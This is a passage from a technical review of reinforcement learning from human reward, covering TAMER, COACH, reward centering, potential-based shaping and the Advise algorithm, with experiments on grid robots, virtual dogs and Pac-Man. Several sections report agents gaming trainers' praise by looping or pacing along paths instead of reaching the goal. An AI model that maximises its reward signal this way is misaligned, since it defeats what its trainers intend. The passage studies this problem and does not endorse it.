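A related method has since worked well with programmed rewards. In *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the agent estimates its average reward and subtracts it from every reward it receives. In the example above, the value of 30 comes entirely from the average of 0.3 per step, so after subtraction the familiar cells would be worth about 0, the same as the unknown ones. In a task that assigned jobs to servers, with a discount factor of 0.999, the typical learned value was about 1,434 without this correction and 0.51 with it. Adding a constant to all the rewards badly affected ordinary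 Q-learning but made little difference to the corrected version. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also reports average improvements from the correction in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

Subtracting the average reward looks like a promising way to deal with praise spread evenly across a trainer's signals. It would not remove a loop that earns more than the average, and the agent would have to update its estimate of the average as trainers become stricter or stop responding. Neither study used live human reward. Naik and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't directly apply to episodic tasks, where subtracting the average can change which policy is best.

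### Adding a way to fail

In the grid experiments so far, the only ending was a good one. A trainer in the episodic version could therefore succeed by punishing everything, which would make the robot finish as soon as possible. Knox and Stone ruled out this strategy by adding a black pit that was closer to the start than the water was. Falling in sent the robot back to the start.

They randomly assigned trainers to four conditions, which combined full or local updates with an episodic or continuing task. All robots used a discount factor of 0.99, and the analysis covers 59 trainers. With full updates, robots did much better in the continuing task, both in reaching the water ten times (p < 0.0001) and in how soon they first reached it (p = 0.013). This is the most direct evidence for using a continuing task, because the trainers came from the same pool and the experiment varied both factors.

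With local updates, the continuing version again had no clear advantage. Knox and Stone had expected the pit to widen the gap between the two versions, but it didn't.

In the episodic task, robots with local updates were more likely to reach the water ten times than robots with full updates (p = 0.04). The researchers suspect that local updates, as the weaker planning method, were less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, these robots did better at the trainer's task because they were worse at maximising the trainer's reward. Better planning can therefore make an agent less useful if its learning objective is wrong.

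### What Knox and Stone recommend

If a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, Knox and Stone recommend that the agent either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing. They favour myopic learning for practical applications, because large tasks will usually require local updates. They recommend far-sighted learning for research, because it could eventually let people teach goals and leave the agent to find better ways of reaching them than the people know.

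The advice for goal-based tasks is well supported within the experiments. The mountain-car models isolate the effect of the discount factor, the live episodic experiment shows that trainers often fail to compensate, and the experiment with the pit compares the two kinds of task. But all the live training used a 30-cell grid and paid online trainers who had only a few minutes to teach. Knox and Stone acknowledge that different instructions, interfaces or algorithms might have produced different results. Someone who trains a household robot for months would have more time to notice its loops and more reason to punish them.

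### Far-sighted learning in later work

The same problem can arise without a bias towards praise. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* and related work, people compare short recordings of behaviour, and the system learns a reward function that explains their choices. If both recordings have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change the difference between their total rewards. The comparisons therefore do not determine the overall level of reward, which can decide whether an agent should finish an episode or avoid finishing it.

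Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied this with simulated preferences in small grids. They compared agents that maximised the total learned reward with agents that maximised only the immediate learned reward. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, which one did better depended, as predicted, on the sign of the best loop's total reward and on whether a good policy should finish. Training on recordings that continued after the episode ended, with zero reward for the extra steps, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

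*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already made Atari games look like one continuous episode to the agent, but for a different reason. The end of an episode can reveal something about the task, such as that dying is bad, and the researchers wanted the agent to learn this only from people.

Choosing a discount factor for these methods is still partly guesswork. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that nobody can observe how a person discounts the future, and that people generally don't discount at the constant rate that reinforcement learning assumes. The paper suggests matching the person's discounting where possible, but calls this advice speculative.

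Among studies of live feedback in larger tasks, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to what Knox and Stone hoped for. Fifty people trained agents that learned from images with a discount factor of 0.99. Two of the three tasks were searching a maze for treasure and catching an opponent. But *GUIDE* adds human reward to a task reward, which in these two tasks is −1 for every step and +10 for success. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) describes the human signal as a number between −1 and 1, so even constant maximum praise would only cancel the step penalty, and a loop that avoids the goal could never earn positive total reward. Episodes in the treasure task also lasted at most 15 seconds.

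GUIDE's success therefore shows that far-sighted agents can use live human feedback in tasks much larger than Kermitbot's grid, but not that they can do so when a person supplies all the reward. *OHP-RL* (2026) trained a real robot arm with both a task reward and occasional human interventions, and still found that learning became harder as tasks got longer. Far-sighted learning from live human reward alone still appears to be an open problem in tasks too large for full sweeps.

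## Feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour: COACH

An agent has an incentive to loop instead of reaching the goal only if it treats reward as something to collect. Trainers may instead mean reward as a comment on behaviour. An owner who says "good dog" may be giving the dog something to seek again, or telling it that its last step was right.

### Payment or comment

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task to distinguish these two uses of reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe it in full and add later experiments. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine tiles. It should walk up two tiles and then right two tiles to a house in the top right corner, without stepping on the four garden tiles at the bottom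 right. After each move, the teacher gives feedback on a slider that runs from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

The researchers compared two models of how the dog might learn. A reward-maximising dog tries to maximise the discounted sum of feedback, as in Q-learning. An action-signalling dog treats feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher considers correct. Suppose a teacher rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one. The action-signalling dog learns to walk to the house, but the reward-maximising dog may do better by repeatedly going up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden. A teacher who thinks of feedback as a reward to be maximised should therefore make sure that the total feedback for such a loop isn't positive.

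In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, covering every possible move in the grid. Thirty-six of the people created at least one positive circuit. For circuits through the garden, the researchers counted only those that the teacher's own answers implied a dog would find worthwhile, so these teachers had not simply misjudged how the rewards and punishments would add up. For example, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing.

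People might have used different parts of the slider for different purposes, because some of the feedback was physical, such as a shock, and some was verbal, such as a scolding. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical feedback and half only verbal. The results were nearly the same in both groups, with 36 of 40 people creating positive circuits in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

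Not all the teachers followed the action-signalling pattern. About 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, but another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. The researchers call this "state training". It would let a reward-maximising dog collect reward on every step by pacing along the path, and would mislead a dog that took every reward to mean "that was the correct move". The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people don't intend reward as a quantity for the learner to maximise than that they all use it to label correct actions.

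### Whether teachers correct the loops

People who judge single moves never see a dog exploit their feedback. In the next experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which its behaviour improved whatever the teacher did, until it walked the six-step loop on the last day. Twenty-four people still gave the loop positive feedback overall. Ho's master's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, reports that 21 of 41 people did so with a longer script that included seven perfect days. By then the average total feedback for the loop was no longer significantly above zero. Rewards for correct steps along the path had fallen steadily but were still about 0.43, close to the value of praise.

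The researchers then let people train real learning algorithms in three experiments with 180 people each. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward and two were action-signalling. All six could learn the task from simulated teachers who gave a large reward at the house and punished mistakes. The human teachers got all six to stay on the path, but often failed to get the reward-maximising learners into the house. The reward-maximising algorithms that were better at finding the most rewarding behaviour were generally harder to teach.

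Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers responded by cutting the rewards that these learners were exploiting. On average, teachers gave reward-maximising learners about as much for correct steps along the path as they gave other learners. This was true when the learner was a virtual child, and even when the learners took no random actions, which should have made the exploitation easier to see.

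The thesis gives a more hopeful account of a similar experiment. Several teachers told Ho that they had realised the dog was trying to get more reward and had changed their feedback. Among teachers whose reward-maximising dogs had a perfect day, rewards along the path had fallen beforehand. But this analysis left out everyone whose dog never had a perfect day, and cutting rewards is one way to produce a perfect day. The thesis shows that some people adapt, while the 2019 results suggest that most don't, at least within the 100 moves allowed in a session.

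Knox and Stone's trainers punished far-sighted Kermitbots more, which does not necessarily contradict this. A robot that goes in circles makes more wrong moves, so a trainer who judges each move exactly as before will punish it more. Ho and colleagues compared feedback for the same correct moves, which is a better test of whether teachers changed their approach.

In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect punishment to work equally well whether it imposes a cost on the recipient or communicates disapproval at no cost to them.

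### The same step from different learners

Even if reward is a comment on an action, it matters what the trainer compares the action with. TAMER assumes that trainers judge an action by itself, regardless of how well the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told online participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each meant. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

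Each person then watched three episodes and gave feedback after every move on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, the dog was bad, alright or good. In the last, every dog took the alright route, so it seemed to be improving, steady or getting worse. The researchers compared the feedback for the first move of the last episode.

| How the dog seemed to be doing | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
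|---|---|---|
| Improving | +9.8 | +24 |
| Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Getting worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to praise the same move that others tended to punish. Earlier studies had found that feedback declines as agents improve, as it did with Cobot. Trainer fatigue could explain that decline, but it doesn't explain why feedback would change from positive to negative.

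The researchers made each dog's ability unusually obvious, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary training. The effect was also far from universal, since the mean in the improving group is so much lower than the median that some people must have punished the move.

### Feedback as the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the advantage is a good model of this kind of feedback. Suppose the trainer considers the bad, alright and good routes to be worth 0, 1 and 2, and the dog always takes the same one. The advantage of each route is its value minus the value of what the dog usually does:

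| Route taken now | Dog usually bad | Dog usually alright | Dog usually good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Alright | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Good | +2 | +1 | 0 |

The table reproduces three practices that behaviour analysts teach to animal trainers. Under *diminishing returns*, the trainer gives less praise for a good action as the animal adopts it, so the good route earns 2, then 1, then 0. With *differential feedback*, a large improvement earns more than a small one. In *policy shaping*, the trainer praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it later, so the alright route goes from +1 to −1. (Policy Shaping is also the name of a separate learning algorithm.)

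Trainers in the user study only partly followed this model. Under the model, they should give positive feedback when the improving dog takes the alright route, about zero when the steady dog takes it and negative feedback when the worsening dog takes it. But the steady dog got clearly negative feedback, on average slightly more negative than the worsening dog got, although that difference was not significant. Trainers may have been comparing the steady dog with a good one. They may also have been annoyed that it had taken the same route three times despite their feedback, which had no effect on its scripted behaviour. The study shows convincingly that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but it does not show that feedback equals the advantage.

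Ho and colleagues' results also fit the direction of change that the model predicts better than the exact values. Their teachers reduced rewards for steps the dog had mastered, but still gave almost full praise after seven perfect days, when the advantage would have been zero.

### When the praise stops

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give an everyday example of why the interpretation matters. A mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor no longer reads his work, but Allen goes on writing that way. If he had written clearly only to earn praise, we would expect him to stop once the praise ended.

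The same thing can happen when a trainer stops giving feedback because the agent has mastered an action. A reward-maximising agent treats the silence as zero reward, so the value it assigns to the action falls with each repetition. It may eventually switch to a worse action, as a TAMER agent that updates at every step may.

An agent that treats feedback as the advantage interprets silence as zero, meaning that the action was no better or worse than its usual behaviour, so it changes nothing. If the trainer is distracted and gives no feedback, the agent keeps what it has learned, including any bad habits the trainer hasn't punished.

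### Deriving COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. (Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar used the same acronym for an unrelated method, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, in which a person tells the agent to increase or decrease something it is doing, such as how sharply it steers.)

COACH starts from a standard result about policy-gradient methods. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, $\pi(s,a)$ the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho$ the discounted reward that the agent can expect from its starting states. The gradient of $\rho$, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase it fastest, is

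$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so raising one must lower others, and the gradients $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state therefore leaves the sum unchanged. If that number is $V^\pi(s)$, the action values become advantages. In practice this is useful because it makes individual updates less variable, as Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explain.

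An agent can't try every action in every state before each update, but it can use the ones it happens to take:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi(s_t,a_t)}\, A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$$

Dividing by the probability of the action stops common actions from having too much influence merely because the agent takes them often. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which learns a value function from reward and uses it to estimate the advantage. COACH leaves out the critic and puts the trainer's feedback $f_{t+1}$ in its place:

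$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi(s_t,a_t)}\, f_{t+1}$$

Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a preference of 0, and converts these preferences into probabilities with the softmax function. Each action starts at 50 percent. The agent takes the first action, the trainer gives +1, and the step size is 0.5. The first preference rises to 0.25 and the second falls to −0.25, which raises the probability of the first action to 62 percent. A punishment of −1 would have lowered it to 38 percent, and no feedback would have left it at 50 percent.

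COACH has no reward model, and this basic update has no discount factor, so the trainer has to consider an action's later consequences, as with TAMER.

### What the convergence result assumes

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's feedback equals, on average, the advantage or the action value under the agent's current policy. Any other policy-gradient method would have the same guarantee if it received the true advantage, so the result depends on how well trainers meet this condition.

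The condition also allows feedback to include any amount that is the same for every action in a state, because that amount cancels out. A generally encouraging trainer who adds 0.5 to every signal would therefore not mislead the basic algorithm on average, as long as actions that would otherwise get silence also receive the 0.5. Similarly, it would do no harm in theory if a trainer compared every action with the best one available instead of with the agent's usual behaviour. Such a comparison might explain the negative feedback for the steady dog.

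Trainers must still judge how good each action is, given what the agent is likely to do next. They can't see the policy's probabilities, so they have to estimate them from the agent's behaviour. In Ho and colleagues' scripted experiment, people's daily ratings of the dog's ability had a correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, but their ratings of its improvement were much less accurate (0.44). Even the 0.95 may overstate how well people judged ability, because the dog's ability never fell during the first seven days, so someone who just gave it a higher rating each day would also have scored well.

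### Reaction time and earlier actions

For use with a live trainer, MacGlashan and colleagues add a delay and an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades over time. At each step the agent updates the trace $e$ and then the policy:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_{t+1}\, e$$

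The delay $d$ is a fixed number of steps that allows for the trainer's reaction time. The trace parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly credit decays for older actions. With $\lambda = 0$, feedback affects only the action from $d$ steps ago. The agent can keep several traces with different values of $\lambda$, and the trainer chooses between them, for example by pressing a separate button to give feedback about a long stretch of behaviour.

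A long trace helps when a trainer comments only at the end of a task, but it brings back some of the problems of maximising reward. If the trainer praises every good step, the trace also credits each action with the praise for later steps, so $\lambda$ works much like a discount factor. With a high $\lambda$, COACH could again learn to prefer a positive circuit. A trainer whose feedback equalled the advantage wouldn't need a trace longer than the feedback delay, because later advantages average to zero and would add only noise.

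### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified version of TAMER in a simulated 8-by-5 grid. The agent had to get from one corner to another without crossing the six cells directly between them. A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. Action feedback also gave +1 for each correct move. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the agent's current policy. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

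| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | learned well | could fail to learn | poor |
| Action | poor, because it avoided finishing | best | nearly as good as TAMER |
| Improvement | mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | best |

With $\lambda = 0.9$, COACH also learned reasonable behaviour from task feedback, though more slowly than Q-learning. The researchers conclude that COACH is robust to different feedback strategies. But they report results with the longer trace only for task feedback, so they don't show that a single setting works for all three strategies.

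Unsurprisingly, each algorithm did best with the feedback that suited its assumptions. The improvement feedback came from a program that knew the agent's exact policy, so the results with that feedback are a best case for COACH. The paper also gives TAMER's update as $\alpha f$, without subtracting the existing prediction. Unless this is a misprint, the simulated agent added up past feedback instead of learning to predict it, so the comparison was not really with TAMER.

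*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* later examined COACH with three types of feedback, based on reward, the correct policy and the advantage. It found that COACH can behave suboptimally with all three. It also proposed a modified version, episodic COACH, and proved that this version converges for each type.

### Training a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose every 33 milliseconds whether to move, turn or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. The delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For +1 and −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier kept about 70 percent of its original share.

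COACH learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, each in under two minutes. TAMER, with the same image features, learned three of them:

| Behaviour | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ball | learned | learned |
| Approach the ball when far away, back off when near | learned | learned |
| Turn away from the ball when far away, back off when near | learned | learned |
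| Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | learned | failed |
| Go to the cylinder, after following the ball there | learned | failed |

For the fourth behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects in view, the COACH robot went from one to the other. The TAMER robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it drifted off course.

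The researchers traced this forgetting to the way TAMER treats weak praise, and reproduced it in a test case. They used many quick presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward.

Suppose, for example, that TAMER predicts a reward of 1.9 for staying and 1.8 for moving forward. The trainer rewards staying with a single press, which is worth 1, less than the prediction. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for staying falls to 1.72, and moving forward becomes the better choice. Skipping silent steps, as the original TAMER does, wouldn't prevent this, because the trainer did give a signal. In COACH, any positive feedback for an action makes that action more likely.

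The trainer taught the fifth behaviour by luring, a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4. The long trace strengthened everything the robot had done on the way, so it later went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER credits a signal only to actions from the last fraction of a second, so it could not learn from this reward.

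The unlearning test identifies a real weakness in TAMER, but the conditions in the rest of the comparison favoured COACH. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, which suit COACH but make TAMER's predictions fall. The researchers describe the results as qualitative and give no success rates over repeated attempts.

The people in the user study trained a scripted dog, and a program supplied the feedback in the grid, so none of these experiments tested whether ordinary people could train a COACH agent. The robot relied on image features the researchers had designed around the colours of the two objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to neural networks for tasks with more complex input. This required several additions to keep learning stable without needing too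 much feedback from the trainer.

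## Feedback as fallible evidence, alone and with a task reward

TAMER and COACH learn only from the trainer, so nothing corrects the trainer's mistakes. In many tasks, a program can also supply a task reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, regard the two signals as complementary. Task reward is flawless because it defines which behaviour is best, but it often carries little information until the task ends. Human reward can distinguish good actions from bad ones immediately, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

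### Adding the two rewards together

The simplest way to combine the signals is to learn from their sum:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $\hat{H}$ is the human reward that a model like TAMER's predicts, and $\beta$ is a weight the designer chooses. Sophie used its trainers' raw signals in much the same way.

Adding the trainer's reward, weighted by $\beta$, to the task reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a program gives Kermitbot −1 for every step until it reaches the water, and the trainer gives +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. With $\beta = 1$, pacing back and forth loses a point every two steps, so the robot should go to the water. With $\beta = 3$, a step forward is worth 2 and a step back −1, so pacing gains a point every two steps. The direct route earns 38 points and then ends, so a robot that doesn't discount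 future reward does better by pacing forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of extra reward can never change the best policy. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the *potential*, assigns a fixed number to every state. This is called *potential-based shaping*. The proof adds up the discounted extra reward along any path:

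$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is 0 in the episode's final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the agent's starting state and is unaffected by its actions. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. Any other form of extra reward that depends only on states and actions will change the best policy in at least one task, though it may be harmless in others.

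In the grid, with no discounting, a suitable potential would be −3 times the number of steps to the water. The robot would then gain 3 points for each step toward the water and lose 3 for each step away from it. Pacing back and forth would earn nothing extra, and every trip from the start to the water would earn the same 57 extra points, however long it took.

A trainer could meet the condition by punishing every step back exactly as strongly as they reward every step forward, but real trainers praise more than they punish, give no feedback on many actions and sometimes press the wrong key. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) points out that infrequent or inconsistent feedback violates the condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasises that the potential must also stay the same over time, so a trainer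 who becomes stricter violates the condition too.

Griffith and colleagues added simulated feedback to the task reward in two small video games. In Frogger, where a frog earns 500 points for crossing a road, the agent could get stuck in endless loops if a single "right" was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost came near.

### Influencing the choice of action instead

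Knox and Stone looked for better ways to combine the signals. They took two reward models from people who had trained TAMER on mountain car, one typical and one the best of 19, and used them to help a new agent that learned from the task reward by Sarsa(λ). They tried eight methods. These four did best:

| Method | How the agent uses the predicted human reward |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | adds it to the task reward |
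| Q augmentation | adds it to the action values, both when choosing and when learning |
| Action biasing | adds it to the action values only when choosing |
| Control sharing | sometimes takes the action that TAMER would take, and otherwise chooses for itself |

In all of these except Q augmentation, the human model's influence shrank by 2 percent after each episode, so about 13 percent remained after 100 episodes. A bad trainer could therefore mislead the agent only temporarily, but good advice faded just as quickly.

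Action biasing earned the most task reward over 500 episodes with both models, followed by control sharing. With the best trainer's model, only these two methods earned more than an agent that did what the model recommended. Sarsa(λ) alone did not catch up with most of the successful combinations even after 1,000 episodes.

One of the other four methods used the highest human reward predicted in each state as a potential. It had the least effect of all eight methods. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it speeds up learning only if the potential shows which states are good. Knox and Stone suggest that human reward mainly conveys which action is better in a given state, which also fits TAMER's failure to learn from a model of states alone. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about how good states are.

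The results depended heavily on the agent's initial action values. If these are too high, trying an action lowers its value. An agent that follows the trainer's advice therefore lowers the values of the recommended actions first, which makes untried bad actions look better by comparison. Nearly all the methods worked better when the initial values were low.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four best methods again on mountain car and on cart pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing again did best on both tasks. Q augmentation came next, while reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole even with the best weight tested. Knox and Stone conclude that methods do better the more directly they affect the choice of action, and worse the more they interfere with learning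 from the task reward. Action biasing uses the human model to guide what the agent tries, but the agent still learns its values from the real results. Reward shaping also leads the agent to learn inflated values, which it has to correct later.

The evidence covers two simple tasks and three human models, one of which a researcher had trained. But the researchers tried a wide range of weights, and the same two methods were also the least sensitive to the choice of weight. This matters because a designer rarely knows the right weight in advance.

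In those experiments, the person had finished training before the agent began learning from task reward. Knox and Stone also built a version in which a trainer could step in at any time. The agent tracked how recently it had been trained in similar situations, gave its model of human reward more weight there, and gradually reduced that weight once training stopped. Both action biasing and control sharing did better than Sarsa(λ) alone, whether training began at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes. But one of the researchers did all the training, and each condition had only three runs, too few to show statistical significance.

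### Treating each signal as a label that may be wrong

Action biasing still requires someone to choose how many points "right" is worth, and the choice matters. In Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, making each signal worth 1,000 points helped the agent when 80 percent of the feedback was correct, but when only 55 percent was correct, the agent learned far worse than it would have with no feedback.

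Their alternative, Advise, treats each signal as evidence about which action is best. After an action, the teacher may label it "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability $C$. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action, the probability that the action is good is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Suppose a frog can hop or wait, and exactly one of these is best. Hopping has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and waiting has no labels. With $C = 0.8$, the probability that hopping is best is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each further "right" label multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, which here is 4. With $C = 0.5$, the labels are no more accurate than coin tosses, so the odds never change. If $C$ is below 0.5, for example because the teacher has mixed up the buttons, a "right" label counts as evidence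 against hopping.

The agent also has its own experience of the task reward. Griffith and colleagues use Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. By repeatedly drawing a value for each action from its range and counting how often each action comes out highest, the agent estimates the probability that each is best. It then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels and rescales them to add up to 1. If the task reward so far gives hopping a probability of 0.3, the combined probability is

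$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.3}{0.94 \times 0.3 + 0.06 \times 0.7} \approx 0.87$$

The two labels outweigh the agent's weak evidence for waiting. If long experience had instead reduced the 0.3 to 0.001, the same labels would raise it only to about 0.016. The labels matter less as the agent becomes surer of what the task reward favours, so Advise needs no schedule for phasing out the teacher.

Multiplying is correct only if the two sources are independent given the best action. Advise also assumes that the teacher knows the right action and that random errors corrupt the feedback before it reaches the agent. It applies each label to the action just taken and does not handle delayed feedback, which methods like TAMER's credit assigner address.

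### Testing Advise with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a program as the teacher, to control how often it gave labels and how many were correct. The table shows how much the labels changed the total reward over 300 games, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than with task reward alone.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
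|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 100% correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10% of actions, 100% correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
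| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight tests and never did noticeably worse than task reward alone. Control sharing, which had worked well for Knox and Stone, did badly with unreliable labels because it leaves some decisions entirely to the teacher.

But the researchers gave Advise the true value of $C$. When 55 percent of the labels were correct, Advise could therefore give each label little weight from the start, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect feedback. The comparison shows how useful it is to know a teacher's reliability, but not how an agent could estimate it.

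The researchers also gave Advise wrong estimates of $C$ when the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent made little use of the labels and learned only slightly faster than it would have without them. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but in general overestimating $C$ can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare and a single mistake goes uncorrected.

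Advise had a clearer advantage in a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states. With half of the actions labelled and 80 percent of labels correct, it still learned faster than task reward alone, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Advise's $C$ depends only on the teacher, but the other methods' settings for how quickly the teacher's influence fades depend on the size of the task, so the researchers would have had to tune them again.

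The formula for several actions assumes that only one is best in each state. Where two or more were equally good, the researchers added a small penalty to the task reward for all but one, though a person might well approve of any of them.

### When people supply the labels

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the approach with 26 volunteers. They watched recordings of Pac-Man games the researchers had played, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to respond. A new agent then played 1,000 games, learning from both the task reward and the completed set of labels. The researchers set $C$ to 0.7 for everyone and used the version of the formula that allows several good actions in a state.

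A simulated teacher labelled the same games, marking a move as bad if it differed from a single policy that always won. The table gives the agents' average scores on two boards.

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would count as approval | 447 | 371 |
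| People told that silence would count as disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. People could recognise several ways of winning, whereas the simulated teacher marked good moves as wrong because they differed from its own.

The published margins of error are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 30 learning runs from each person's labels came from 30 separate people. But even if all the variation came from differences between people, the margins would be roughly 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second, so the human teachers' leads of 18 and 41 points would probably hold. The result is about the quality of the labels, though, since nobody was teaching an agent that responded.

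People gave no label for about 30 percent of the moves. Advise learns nothing from an unlabelled move, so Cederborg and colleagues tried counting silence as either "good" or "bad". Counting it as good worked better on both boards, even when people had used silence to mean that a move was bad.

The researchers attribute this result to the quality of the recorded moves, rather than to people being silent when they are content. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, so an agent would benefit from favouring any recorded move. The agent did significantly better when the researchers labelled every recorded move as good than when they labelled every one as bad, although neither set of labels contained any human judgement. Counting silence as approval might have done harm if the recordings had been of a beginner.

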